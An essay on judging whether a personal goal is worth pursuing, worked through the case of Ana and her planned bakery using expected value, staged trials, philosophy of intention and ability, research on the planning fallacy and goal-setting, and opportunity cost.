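Ana's goal is possible, but she has only a 0.25 chance of achieving it. Raz's principle that a plan must offer a reasonable chance of success doesn't settle whether this is enough, because it doesn't specify a probability and no single probability would suit every goal. The chance an agent needs depends on how much she values success and what she would have to sacrifice to attempt it.

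### The break-even probability

Let p be an agent's chance of success if she tries, V the value of success to her, and C the cost of trying. Assume that she pays C whether she succeeds or not, and that failure gives her nothing. If she could make the same attempt many times, she would gain V in a fraction p of them and pay C every time. On average, each attempt would be worth:

p × V − C

This average is the expected value of the attempt. It is zero when p equals C / V, the break-even probability. The attempt is worth more to her than it costs if p is higher than that, and less if p is lower.

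For Ana, V is 100 and C is 30, so her break-even probability is 0.30. Her chance of success is 0.25, so committing fully is worth 0.25 × 100 − 30 = −5, which makes it a slightly bad bet by her own valuation. It would be a good bet if she valued the bakery at more than 120, or if the attempt cost her less than 25.

How likely success must be depends on how valuable the goal is and how much the attempt requires. A critic who says that no goal is rational without at least an even chance of success would have to tell a patient not to spend an afternoon applying for a drug trial that has a one-in-ten chance of curing her. He would have no objection to someone who pays 90 for a 60 per cent chance of something she values at 100. Changing the minimum doesn't help, because some goals will be valuable enough and easy enough to attempt with a smaller chance, and others will require too much even if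 they meet the minimum.

So a critic who warns Ana that bakeries often fail must also show that her chance of success is too small to justify what she would give up.

The formula leaves out what Ana might gain from a failed attempt and her chance of getting a bakery without trying. If she failed but came away with skills that she valued at 10, the attempt would be worth 2.5 instead of −5. She should also allow for the 0.01 chance that her aunt will give her a bakery if she doesn't try. The attempt then adds only 0.24 to her chance and, leaving the skills aside, is worth −6.

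An average may also matter little to someone who gets only one attempt. Even if the bakery were a good bet on average, Ana might refuse it because a single failure would ruin her. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a decision theory on which a rational choice can depend on the agent's attitude to risk as well as on the average. On that theory, Ana could reasonably want a better chance than 0.30 if she is cautious, or accept a lower one if she is bolder.

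### Paying for the attempt in stages

Ana doesn't have to spend all 30 at once. For 5 she can run a market stall for a season and see how her bread sells. Suppose, unrealistically, that the stall shows for certain whether the bakery would succeed. If the answer is yes, she spends the remaining 25 and gains 100, which leaves her 75 better off from that point. If the answer is no, she stops. The plan is now worth:

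−5 + 0.25 × 75 = 13.75

The bakery is no more likely to succeed than before, and it still costs 30 in total if she goes through with it. But in the three cases out of four where it would have failed, she loses 5 instead of 30.

Real trials make mistakes. Suppose the stall does well in 90 per cent of the cases in which the bakery would succeed, and in 20 per cent of those in which it would not. Ana can work out the value of the plan in four steps:

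1. The chance that the stall does well is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375.
2. If it does well, her chance of success rises to 0.225 / 0.375 = 0.6.
3. Going on is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 25 = 35.
4. The whole plan is worth −5 + 0.375 × 35 = 8.125.

If the stall does badly, her chance of success falls to 0.04. Going on would then be worth 4 − 25 = −21, so she should stop. If she went on whatever the result, she would pay 30 for the same 0.25 chance as before and the plan would again be worth −5, so the stall is worth running only if she is willing to stop after a bad result.

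The option of stopping also lowers the chance that she needs at the outset:

| Plan | Value at a 0.25 chance | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | −5 | 0.30 |
| Stall that is never wrong | 13.75 | about 0.07 |
| Stall that is sometimes wrong | 8.125 | about 0.14 |

An unlikely goal is therefore less faulty if the agent can find out that it won't work before she has put much into it. A critic should ask when she would know, and how much time, money and effort she would have used by then. Some goals can't be tested this way, such as jumping across a ravine, which can't be tried partway. Some trials also test the wrong thing. Ana might learn from running a stall that people like her bread, but not whether she could sell enough of it to pay the rent on a shop.

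Ana may also be able to raise her chance of success by training. If the stall does badly, she will also face the problem of giving up something she has begun.

### Does intending require a belief about success?

If goals are judged by expected value, it is reasonable to pursue one that you will almost certainly fail to achieve, as long as success would be valuable enough. On a rival view, a low chance of success can be a problem even when the expected value is high, because a person can't properly intend to do something without a suitable belief about whether she will do it.

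Paul Grice defended a strong version of this view in his lecture *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971). He held that someone who intends to do something must believe she will do it. In his example, a man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. His listener objects that he should have said he hoped to go, or that he intended to go if he could. By this standard, Ana doesn't intend to own a profitable bakery, since she thinks she probably won't.

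Donald Davidson thought this requirement was too strong. He imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and doubts that the tenth will be legible. If it is legible, he has made ten copies intentionally, although he never believed he would.

Michael Bratman proposed a weaker condition in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He allowed that someone can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he may forget once he is on his bicycle. But he thought it irrational to intend to do something while believing that one won't do it, because our plans have to fit with what we expect to happen. Whether Ana meets this condition depends on whether giving herself a 0.75 chance of failure counts as believing that she will fail. If it does, the condition again sets a fixed minimum chance of success, and the patient who applies for the drug trial is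 open to the same criticism.

The usual reply is that one can intend only to try. The patient intends to apply, which she is sure she can do, and she hopes to be cured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar suggestion about someone who believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car. He is unwilling to steal it, but thinks there is a very small chance he could make it by bicycle. Perhaps he shouldn't *intend* to arrive on time, but he can still have it as a goal.

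This reply seems good enough for our purposes. Ana can aim at a profitable bakery and choose means to it, whether or not philosophers call her state of mind an intention. Bratman's condition is still useful as a warning that someone who is only trying shouldn't make other plans that depend on success. If Ana takes out a mortgage she could repay only from the bakery's profits, she is planning as if she believed the bakery would succeed.

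### Marušić on resolving against the evidence

Promising to try is sometimes not enough. A groom who promises only to *try* to be faithful, for example, doesn't reassure anyone. *The Promising Puzzle* sets out the difficulty with promising more: if people should promise only what they rationally believe they will do, and believe only what their evidence supports, then they shouldn't make many of their most important promises, such as promises to stay faithful or to quit smoking.

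Marušić (2013) argues in *Promising against the Evidence* that such promises can be both sincere and rational. When it is up to us whether we do something, our practical reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. A smoker with excellent reasons to quit can therefore rationally believe that she will, even though many people like her have failed.

Marušić takes the same view of resolutions, as Morton and Paul (2019) explain in *Grit*. Someone who resolves to run a marathon should believe he will run it, or his resolution is insincere. He can use the drop-out rate to decide whether to enter and how hard to train, but he shouldn't use it to predict that he might drop out.

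In *Agency and Evidence* (2022), Marušić and Schwenkler give an example that helps to explain why: a marathon that allots its starting places by lottery. A runner can only estimate her chance of getting a place, but if she gets one, whether she runs is up to her. If she treated that as another lottery, she would be predicting what she will do when she needs to decide. They add that she would also be wrong to ignore the evidence. The argument doesn't extend to impossible goals, because what is impossible is not up to us, as Marušić says in the 3:AM interview *Evidence agency and bad faith*.

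He argues in *Promising to Try* (2015) that promising to try doesn't avoid the problem. If trying requires someone to resist temptation, then promising to try goes against the evidence as much as the original promise did. If it doesn't, the promise is too weak. This is a good point about smokers and grooms, but it matters less for Ana, because she hasn't promised anyone a bakery and temptation is not her main obstacle.

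A case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests otherwise. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book. To do so he must accept the commission, but if he accepts it, he is very unlikely to write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same situation, except that he would very probably write it. Many people think that Procrastinate has less reason to accept than Dispatch, even though only his own habits would stop him from writing the review. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects to saying that Procrastinate ought to decline, because if he also ought to accept and write the review, he can't do everything he ought to do.

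This disagreement can change whether a goal seems worth pursuing. Suppose that Ana's 0.25 combines a 0.5 chance that she will stick with the bakery for three years and a 0.5 chance that it will become profitable if she does. A bank considering a loan to her should multiply the two. But if Marušić is right, once Ana has resolved to persevere, she can count on doing so rather than treat it as a matter of chance. Her chance of success is then 0.5, and full commitment is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20.

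That is a big difference to justify with a resolution. If Ana has dropped her last four projects after a few months, despite resolving each time not to, the bank's figure is a better guide to what will happen to her money. Marušić's argument is more convincing when Ana has a new reason to think this resolution will hold.

In any case, it covers only part of her goal. Morton and Paul quote his definition, on which something is up to us if we won't fail as long as we try and keep trying. A profitable bakery isn't up to Ana, since it may fail even if she perseveres. They argue that nearly all goals that require grit are like this. A strong student with a funded place on a PhD programme doesn't know at the start whether continued effort will be enough. If she turns down a well-paid job and moves across the country for the degree while still unsure that she will get it, nobody would call her insincere.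 Morton and Paul conclude that an agent can commit to a goal as long as she believes that success is possible.

### How much should a setback lower her confidence?

Even if Ana can start with low expectations, she will still have to decide how to interpret bad news. Morton and Paul think that people often give up long-term goals because they lose confidence that more effort will work, rather than because their willpower fails. Losing confidence can be reasonable. Most successful novelists receive many rejections, but far more people receive them and never succeed, so a rejection is evidence that an aspiring novelist is less likely to succeed.

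Maximising expected value seems to require quitting as soon as something else looks like a better bet. Morton and Paul point out that someone always ready to do this would rarely finish anything long and difficult, unless she was lucky enough to meet no obstacles. But refusing to reconsider doesn't solve the problem, because quitting is often right and someone who won't look at bad news can't learn from it how to improve.

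Morton and Paul's own proposal concerns a person's evidential threshold, their term for how compelling new evidence must be before she changes her mind. Thresholds vary with circumstances. Someone who cares a great deal whether the bank is open will want better evidence than someone who is only curious. Morton and Paul argue that the evidence about a distant goal often allows more than one reasonable conclusion. Within that reasonable range, a person can use the threshold that best serves her goals, which will usually be a higher one once she has committed herself to something difficult.

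They give the example of a student choosing what to study. One disastrous grade on an English paper may be enough for her to rule out English, because other subjects would suit her just as well. Once she has chosen physics, a single bad exam shouldn't be enough to convince her that she can't do it. She still takes the exam into account, and may need to study differently because of it. She also keeps track of her bad results, and if enough of them accumulate, she sharply lowers her estimate of her chances.

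This doesn't excuse every stubborn person. Morton and Paul consider an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, has always failed, and resolves to become a world-class runner. Her resolution doesn't change the evidence she already had, which was conclusive by any acceptable standard.

They also think the right threshold depends on what failure would do to the agent. A student from a poor family who fails a course may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to take early warnings seriously. They repeat an observation that the psychologist Claude Steele heard from a colleague about organic chemistry at Princeton, where a bad grade can end a student's hopes of medical school. When students were struggling, advisers suggested dropping the course and taking it another way. Most white and Asian students agreed, but Black students more often persisted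 and got low grades. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how perseverance can hurt someone. Some Princeton students sat through the whole course once before taking it for a grade, which gave them a low-stakes trial much like Ana's stall.

Morton and Paul think a determined person needs a special way of forming beliefs, because if she accepted that her chances were poor and acted on hope, she would have two conflicting answers to the same question. They compare this to climbing a ladder that one believes is unsound. The comparison is unfair to people with a lot to gain, since poor odds may already justify the attempt if success is valuable enough, and then no conflict arises. Morton and Paul accept this, but they want to defend people who have other good options, such as the PhD student who could more easily become a lawyer.

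*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul disregard the importance of freedom, and so have trouble coordinating how an agent deliberates before and after she commits herself. The physics student shows why this might be a problem. One bad grade could have ruled out physics before she chose it, but an equally bad grade afterwards does not, even though only her decision has changed. Morton and Paul could answer that the decision gives her a new need to guard against giving up too soon. That explains why a higher threshold is useful to her, but it is less clear that she could see this as her reason for discounting the grade and still think she was judging her chances honestly.

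Ana has a more practical difficulty, because she thinks in probabilities. If the stall does badly, her chance of success is 0.04. If her commitment let her go on believing that it is 0.25, she would carry on with a plan worth −5. Morton and Paul prefer to discuss plain beliefs and don't work out the details for degrees of confidence. They would probably say that a whole season of poor sales is compelling evidence at any reasonable threshold. Their account is more helpful for a slow week or a rude review, when nobody can say exactly how strong the evidence is and a tired baker may make too much of it. Ana can also run the stall before she commits to the bakery, while she has no reason to raise her threshold.

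### How well people judge their chances

All of Ana's calculations depend on her estimate of 0.25, and people are often too optimistic about their own projects. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named one form of this optimism the planning fallacy. People who commit it are confident that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. The Sydney Opera House is a famous example. It was originally expected to be finished early in 1963 for $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million.

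Large building projects may run late because their supporters gave low estimates to win approval. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, therefore studied ordinary tasks. They asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by that date.

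A thesis finished late is still finished, so these figures don't directly measure how often people achieve their goals. But Ana's goal has a three-year limit, so taking four years would mean missing it. In another of the studies, students described a piece of academic work that they meant to finish within a week and predicted when they would finish it. On average, they gave themselves a 74 per cent chance of meeting their predicted time, but they met it in 37 per cent of cases.

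Buehler and colleagues then asked students to think aloud while they made a prediction. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were plans for the task, 3 per cent were about problems that might arise and 1 per cent were about past problems. People seem to predict by imagining how they will do the work, and their plans rarely allow for interruptions such as illness.

Reminding people of the past didn't help much by itself. In one experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer assignment. Of those who predicted without any prompting, 29 per cent finished by the time they had predicted. Of those who first recalled how close to the deadline they had usually finished similar work, 38 per cent did. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen. In that group 60 per cent finished by the time they had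 predicted, and the average prediction was almost exactly right. Their individual predictions were no closer to the truth than those of the other groups, but they were as likely to be too late as too early.

Asking someone else has similar limits. The students doing the assignment predicted that they would take 5.5 days and actually took 6.8, while other students who read about them predicted 8.5. The observers paid more attention to past performance, but they were too pessimistic and no more accurate. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) suggests that outsiders can also be too hopeful. It reports that online prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, overestimate how often people achieve their own goals.

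According to *Backward planning*, later researchers have found that people tend to underestimate completion times in many kinds of personal, academic and office work. They agree less about why this happens and how far it extends. Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, argues that many of these errors may come from features of the task and not from wishful thinking. If so, telling Ana to be less hopeful may do little good, and she would be better off finding out how long other bakeries took to make a profit. *Self-regulation of time* notes that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate the time they need. It also distinguishes predicting how many minutes a task will take from predicting the date it will be done. Ana is predicting a date, as the students in 1994 were.

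If people tend to start out too optimistic, Morton and Paul's advice becomes riskier, because a higher threshold makes an agent slower to revise her initial estimate. Ana should therefore estimate her chances with particular care before she commits. She should start from what happened to similar bakeries, then adjust for anything that makes hers different.

She can also check how much an error in her estimate would matter. If her chance is actually 0.15, full commitment is worth −15, but the plan with the imperfect stall is still worth 0.875. If her chance is 0.10, that plan is worth −2.75, and she shouldn't even rent the stall.

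## Is the goal within this agent's abilities?

Ana puts her chance of success at 0.25. Someone who holds a quarter of the tickets in a raffle has the same chance but can improve it only by buying more tickets, while Ana might improve hers by learning to run a business. The odds alone don't show this difference, so a critic also has to ask how far success depends on the agent's abilities, and which of those she lacks.

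### Luck and control

Winning the lottery is possible, since people do win it, but a player can do nothing to help beyond buying a ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports a similar example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life and be unable to do it again. It would be odd to say that he had the ability for one throw and lost it by the next.

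Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from the ability to do something intentionally. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll one, because she did. To be able to roll a six intentionally, she would need some control over the result, and nobody has that with a fair die. Philosophers disagree about how much control intentional ability requires, and it may be a matter of degree.

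A goal requires ability in the intentional sense, because the agent has to choose steps that lead to the end more reliably than chance would. Winning the lottery is closer to a wish than a goal, since the player has nothing to plan beyond buying a ticket. Buying one can still be rational if it is cheap enough to be worth the hope.

Kenny also noticed that a person may be able to do one of two things without being able to do either in particular. He could, on request, pick a card that was either red or black, but he couldn't specifically pick a red one or specifically pick a black one. Similarly, a good student may be able to get into one of ten universities even though no amount of work would secure her a place at any particular one. An agent who is unable to achieve a specific goal may therefore still be able to achieve a broader version of it.

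### Would she succeed if she tried?

The best-known theory of ability is the conditional analysis:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to.

This gives the right answer in many ordinary cases. The novice would almost certainly miss the bull if he tried for it now, so he lacks the ability. It also suggests an obvious test of what someone can do, which is to let her try.

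Keith Lehrer gives the main counterexample to the conditional analysis. He imagines being offered a bowl of sweets when he has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take a red one, he would take it, so the analysis implies that he is able to. But he is unable to take one, because he can't bring himself to choose it. A critic makes the same mistake when he tells someone who is terrified of public speaking that she could do it if she tried.

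The analysis also has trouble with a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it isn't true that she would have succeeded if she tried, yet she hasn't lost the ability to putt. Its defenders answer by distinguishing general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she is at the line with a racquet and ball and nothing prevents her from serving. On this view, the golfer lacked the specific ability to make that putt but kept the general ability to make putts like it.

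Other philosophers compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone struck it. Similarly, perhaps a person has an ability if she is disposed to succeed when she tries, even if something gets in her way this time. This solves the problem of the golfer, but Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that these accounts share some of the conditional analysis's problems. Lehrer's case is a likely example, since the man may well be disposed to take a red sweet *when he tries*.

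Romy Jaster's own theory is more useful for judging goals. In simplified form, it holds that someone has the ability to do something if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. The golfer meets this standard, but the novice doesn't. The theory doesn't help much with a person who can't form the intention at all, so a critic still has to consider her will separately.

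He also has to decide which situations are relevant. Simon Kittle points out that people can exercise some abilities in many conditions and others only in a few, like a player who can serve well only in still air with no distractions. Even if Ana sold every loaf she baked for the school fair, that is weak evidence that she could sell two hundred loaves to strangers on a wet Tuesday, which is what a bakery requires. Because her goal has a deadline, a general ability isn't enough. Within three years she must also have premises, money and whatever else she needs to use it.

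### What does she lack?

In work published after his death, David Lewis suggested that a person can do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. If so, a critic who thinks a goal is beyond someone should be able to name the obstacle. It may be a lack of skill, resources, knowledge or will. Checking for these in that order makes sense because people are quick to blame a lack of will for failures with other causes.

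Someone who lacks a skill usually has to practise, so the critic should ask how long that would take. A forty-year-old who has never danced will not become a principal ballerina and should give up that goal, but she has time to learn to dance. Ellen Fridland adds that a skilled person can adjust her actions to suit her circumstances and overall aim. By that standard, a baker who can follow a recipe but can't adjust it for a different flour still has something to learn.

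A lack of resources isn't a flaw in the agent. Advising the tennis player without a racquet to train harder would waste her time. She should either make getting a racquet an interim goal or put off the original goal until she can get one. If she can't get one before her deadline, the goal is practically impossible for her, however skilled she is.

Knowledge is separate from skill. A retired ski instructor whose body no longer lets him ski may still know how it is done and be able to teach others. He should give up skiing as a goal, but he could aim to train a champion. Someone facing a locked safe has the opposite problem. She can turn the dial to any number but doesn't know the combination. Her next goal should be to find it out, and she should drop the original goal only if that is impossible or would take more than the contents are worth.

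The last possible obstacle is the agent's will. If, like Lehrer's man, she can't bring herself to try, she may need treatment or a way to reach the goal that avoids what she fears. It is harder to know what to say about someone who could carry out the plan but predictably won't.

### What she could do and what she will do

Professor Procrastinate could write a good review, but if he agrees to write one, he almost certainly won't do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to Holly Smith in 1978, before Jackson and Pargetter took it up, and gives a version with more at stake, in which a graduate student asks him to review a paper before her job talk. If he agrees and does it, she will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, she will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If he agrees but doesn't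 do it, she will get no offer.

Possibilists say that the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists say that he should decline, because that will be better for the student. The two sides can agree about everything the professor is able to do, but they disagree about whether his future laziness is a fact he should plan around or a choice he should make differently.

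Christopher Woodard applies the question to self-interest, which is closer to the subject of goals. Smith would benefit from a flight, but she is afraid of flying. If she bought a ticket, she wouldn't board the plane and would waste the money. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. Most people advising her would probably agree.

Possibilists can accept the advice without accepting actualism by saying that Smith ought to buy the ticket and fly, but that, *given that she won't fly*, she ought to save her money. Fred Feldman adds that good advice isn't always true. If a child always does the opposite of what he hears, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. But giving useful, untrue advice would be awkward for someone who has to judge a goal honestly, since Smith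 deserves a true and useful answer about whether to buy the ticket.

Actualism makes excuses too easy. The professor escapes a duty to the student only because he is the sort of person who would neglect it. Likewise, anyone could reject a demanding goal by correctly predicting that she would give up after a month. The possibilist can fairly reply that she is predicting her own decision, and that she could decide otherwise.

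Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, defend actualism but accept part of the possibilist's view. They think the professor ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write the review. He can't do both, and they admit that this seems to refute their view. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their answer. He ought to say no only because he wouldn't write the review if he said yes. If he did say yes and write it, it would no longer be true that he ought to say no, so he would have done everything he ought. Another post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), quotes their explanation that the right options to compare depend on which question one is asking.

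Separating the two "oughts" is useful for judging goals, although some critics fairly object that the professor still doesn't know which one to act on. Whether a goal is worth having as a whole depends on what the agent could do if she saw it through, while whether she should take the next expensive step depends on what she would do after taking it. For example, Smith can keep the goal of flying and still be wrong to buy a ticket today.

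Holly Smith offered a way to tell when a prediction should count. On the account of ability she came to prefer, a person can now do something later only if she would do it later, supposing she wanted to now. If a firm decision today would get the professor to write the review, he should make that decision, and his record does not excuse him from doing so. If he would put it off whatever he decided today, he should treat that as a fixed obstacle for now, much like a lack of time.

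He may still be able to remove the obstacle in another way. In a case from Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Apathetic Andy could give his spare money to charity tomorrow, but he will do so only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which bores him. If he plays video games instead, he will spend the money on more games. Under possibilism he may play the games, since he *could* do so and still give the money away. Under actualism he ought to read. Actualism is the more demanding view here, and it is better advice for anyone with a weak will, who should look for something they will actually do now that makes them more likely to do the rest.

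Predictions about people are rarely as certain as in these stories. *Probabilism*, which treats the future as open, claims to reconcile the intuitions on both sides. In any case, Ana has to work with probabilities. Suppose again that her 0.25 is the product of a 0.5 chance of persevering for three years and a 0.5 chance of making a profit if she does. If she found a business partner who would hold her to the plan, her chance of persevering might rise to 0.7. Her overall chance would then be 0.35, and full commitment would be worth 5 instead of −5. The plan would be worth pursuing as long as the arrangement with the partner cost Ana less than 5.

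### Hard goals and the limits of ability

Many people respond to a lack of ability by setting a harder target. There is a lot of evidence that this works for people who already know what to do. By 2004 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham could point to more than 500 studies in which specific, challenging goals led to better performance than vague ones such as "do your best". Seijts and Latham (2005), in *Learning versus performance goals*, describe truck drivers at the Weyerhaeuser timber company who received a target for daily trips. The drivers started using their radios to make sure a truck was always at the logging site when there were logs to load. They already knew how to use a radio, and the target gave them a reason to use it for this.

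A harder goal can lead someone to make fuller use of the abilities she has, but it doesn't give her the ones she lacks. In their 2002 review of goal-setting research, Locke and Latham reported that performance rises with the difficulty of the goal until people reach the limit of their ability or lose their commitment, and then levels off or falls.

A goal can get in the way of acquiring the abilities it requires. In 1989 Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman published experiments in which 1,010 US Air Force trainees learned a simulated air traffic control task. Trainees given a specific, high target while they were still learning the task did worse than those told only to do their best. A target set after they had some practice helped. Kanfer and Ackerman argued that beginners need all their attention to work out how to do the task, and that keeping track of a target uses up some of it.

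Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, tested a different remedy on 114 business students who had to draw up schedules. Compared with telling students to do their best, giving them a target for results led to more correct schedules when the task was simple but fewer when it was complex. Students did best on the complex version when they had a learning goal, which was to discover a certain number of strategies for doing the task well. Seijts and Latham (2001), in *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals*, found the same advantage for learning goals in a class-scheduling task.

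Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004), in *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*, used a longer and more realistic exercise. Each of 170 business students ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, starting with 7 per cent of the market. After the eighth round the government deregulated the industry, and strategies that had worked stopped working so well. The researchers assigned the students at random to three groups with different goals:

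| Goal | Students | Average final market share | Students who reached 21 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 59 | 7.5% | 6 |
| Reach 21 per cent of the market | 61 | 6.4% | 1 |
| Find and use six strategies | 50 | 11.1% | 8 |

The students aiming for 21 per cent were the least likely to reach it. Those with the learning goal looked up more information, spent about 12 minutes longer on the exercise and were more committed to their goal. Commitment fell over time in both groups, but it fell further among students with the market-share target, probably because they could see that they were missing it. A manager watching them might have mistaken their lack of a strategy for a lack of determination.

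The final market share in the target group wasn't significantly different from that in the "do your best" group, so the study shows that the target didn't help, not that it did harm. The researchers told students that 21 per cent was difficult but attainable, yet only 15 of the 170 attained it, so a more realistic target might have worked better. They also told only the learning group that thinking about strategies leads to higher performance, which may explain some of that group's advantage. Latham co-wrote all three studies that favour learning goals, so replications by other researchers are especially valuable.

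Seijts and Latham later wrote that the learning group's market share was almost twice that of the target group. But it was 73 per cent higher at the end, and about 48 per cent higher on average across the measurements taken during the exercise. These are still big differences, given that the groups' instructions differed by only a few sentences.

The learning group's goal was to find strategies for increasing market share, and they knew that market share was what ultimately mattered. So the study supports adding a learning goal to an ambitious one, not abandoning the ambition. The timing also matters. Seijts and colleagues report that a learning goal makes performance worse when people already have the skill, because they look for new methods when they should be getting on with the work. Seijts and Latham advise a new golfer to learn how to hold the club and when to use which iron before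 worrying about a score of 95.

### How well people judge their own skill

To follow that advice, a person has to know whether she is still a beginner. In a series of studies from 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on grammar, logic and humour and asked them how they compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter were on average at the 12th percentile, but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill often lack the knowledge they would need to notice that they lack it.

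Other researchers doubt that explanation. Any test involves some luck, so some of the people with the lowest scores are better than their scores suggest. And if nearly everyone thinks she is a little above average, the worst performers will overestimate themselves the most, even if they are no worse than others at judging their own ability. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that these two effects account for most of the pattern. But on either explanation, a weak performer who thinks she is slightly above average greatly overestimates her ability.

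In 2014, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses, each a statistical summary of many studies. The average correlation between how people rated their abilities and how they performed was 0.29. People who think they are good at something tend to be better at it, but the ratings account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in performance. People rated themselves more accurately on specific abilities than on broad ones, and more accurately when the task was familiar.

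Ana should therefore ask whether she can work out what a loaf costs her to make, rather than whether she would be good at running a business. She can answer the first question more reliably, by doing the calculation and having an accountant check it. However, Seijts and colleagues cite research in which people who cared most about proving their competence were less likely to ask for feedback. They may need it most, if wanting to look capable keeps them from finding out whether they are.

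### Ana's course

Suppose that Ana goes through the four possible obstacles and finds that she bakes well, can raise the money and has finished most of what she has started, but has never set a price or managed staff. A course in running a small food business would cost her 6, on the scale she uses for everything else, and raise her chance of success from 0.25 to 0.40. Full commitment without the stall was worth −5. With the course it is worth:

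0.40 × 100 − (30 + 6) = 4

A goal that isn't worth pursuing with her current abilities can be worth pursuing if she first sets out to improve them. The critic was right that she didn't know how to run a bakery, but that doesn't show she should give up the goal.

The course could be less effective than this and still be worth taking. Success is worth 100 to Ana, so the course improves her plan if it raises her chance of success by more than 0.06. But full commitment is worthwhile only if her chance ends up above 0.36. If the course raised it to 0.33, the plan would be better than before but still not worthwhile.

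Ana could also take the course and then run the market stall. If the stall is as reliable a guide as before, it will do well with a probability of 0.48, and a good season will raise her chance of success from 0.40 to 0.75. The whole plan is then worth:

−6 − 5 + 0.48 × (75 − 25) = 13

The stall without the course was worth 8.125, so the course adds about 5 to that plan, compared with 9 when she commits herself fully at the start. The course adds less to the stall plan because the stall already lets her stop before she loses much.

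Ana should be as careful with the figure of 0.40 as she was with 0.25, particularly if it comes from the people selling the course. If the course taught her nothing useful, full commitment would be worth −11, while the plan with the stall would still be worth 2.125. She can reduce the risk by setting specific learning goals for the first few weeks, such as finding five ways to cut waste and pricing ten products so that each covers its costs. By the end of the course, before she has rented anything, she will know whether she can do these things.

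## Does the goal cost more than it is worth?

Ana put the cost of the bakery at 30 by valuing her savings and free time at what they are worth to her in ordinary life, as a cushion against bad luck and a chance to rest. She did not count the value of any other project she could use them for. If she has such a project, the bakery may cost her more than she thinks.

### What counts as a cost

Pursuing a goal uses up resources such as money, time and effort, which leaves less of them for other goals. The means also have side effects. A baker who gets up at three every morning may hurt her back and see little of her family.

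We can easily count the same cost twice. Ana's savings matter to her because of what she can do with them, so the money she spends on an oven and the holiday she can't take as a result are one cost. Economists avoid this problem by valuing resources at their opportunity cost, which is how much the agent values the best alternative use she gives up. If Ana could spend a free Saturday gardening or visiting a friend, but not both, the bakery costs her only the one she would have preferred. A sore back from the work is an extra cost, because she would not have had it otherwise. Money she has already spent and can't recover doesn't count, since it is gone whatever she does next.

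A very costly goal can look impossible. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, remarks that a goal requiring half a country's national product is attainable only in a very restricted sense. It seems clearer to say that the country could attain the goal but would have to give up too much else. The government can then see what it would have to value less to go ahead.

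### The goal or the level?

Many goals come in degrees, and the last degree is often the most expensive. Suppose that Tom, a retired engineer, wants to learn Spanish well enough to pass for a native speaker. On his own scale, the possible levels look like this:

| Level | Total value | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can hold a conversation | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Fluent | 80 | 35 | 45 |
| Passes for a native speaker | 85 | 75 | 10 |

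Tom's goal of passing for a native Spanish speaker is worth its total cost, because its value is 85 and its cost is 75. But going from fluent to native adds 5 to the value and 40 to the cost. That 40 is the marginal cost of the extra step, and because it exceeds the added value, he has set his goal too high. If the goal cost 95 in total, it would no longer be worth its total cost either, and a critic might tell him to give up Spanish. That would be bad advice, because he could still gain 45 by stopping at fluency.

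When a goal costs too much, the critic should ask whether a lower level of it would be worth its cost. Often one would, and then the fault is in the level, not the goal. The exceptions are goals with no useful lower level, such as building a bridge across a ravine.

### Can saving lives on the road cost lives elsewhere?

Sweden's Vision Zero aims for the highest possible level of road safety. In *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999), the Norwegian road-safety researcher Rune Elvik designed a hypothetical programme for Norway with that aim and estimated that it would cut road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. But it would also make Norwegians poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger, so he concluded that the programme might cause more deaths than it prevented.

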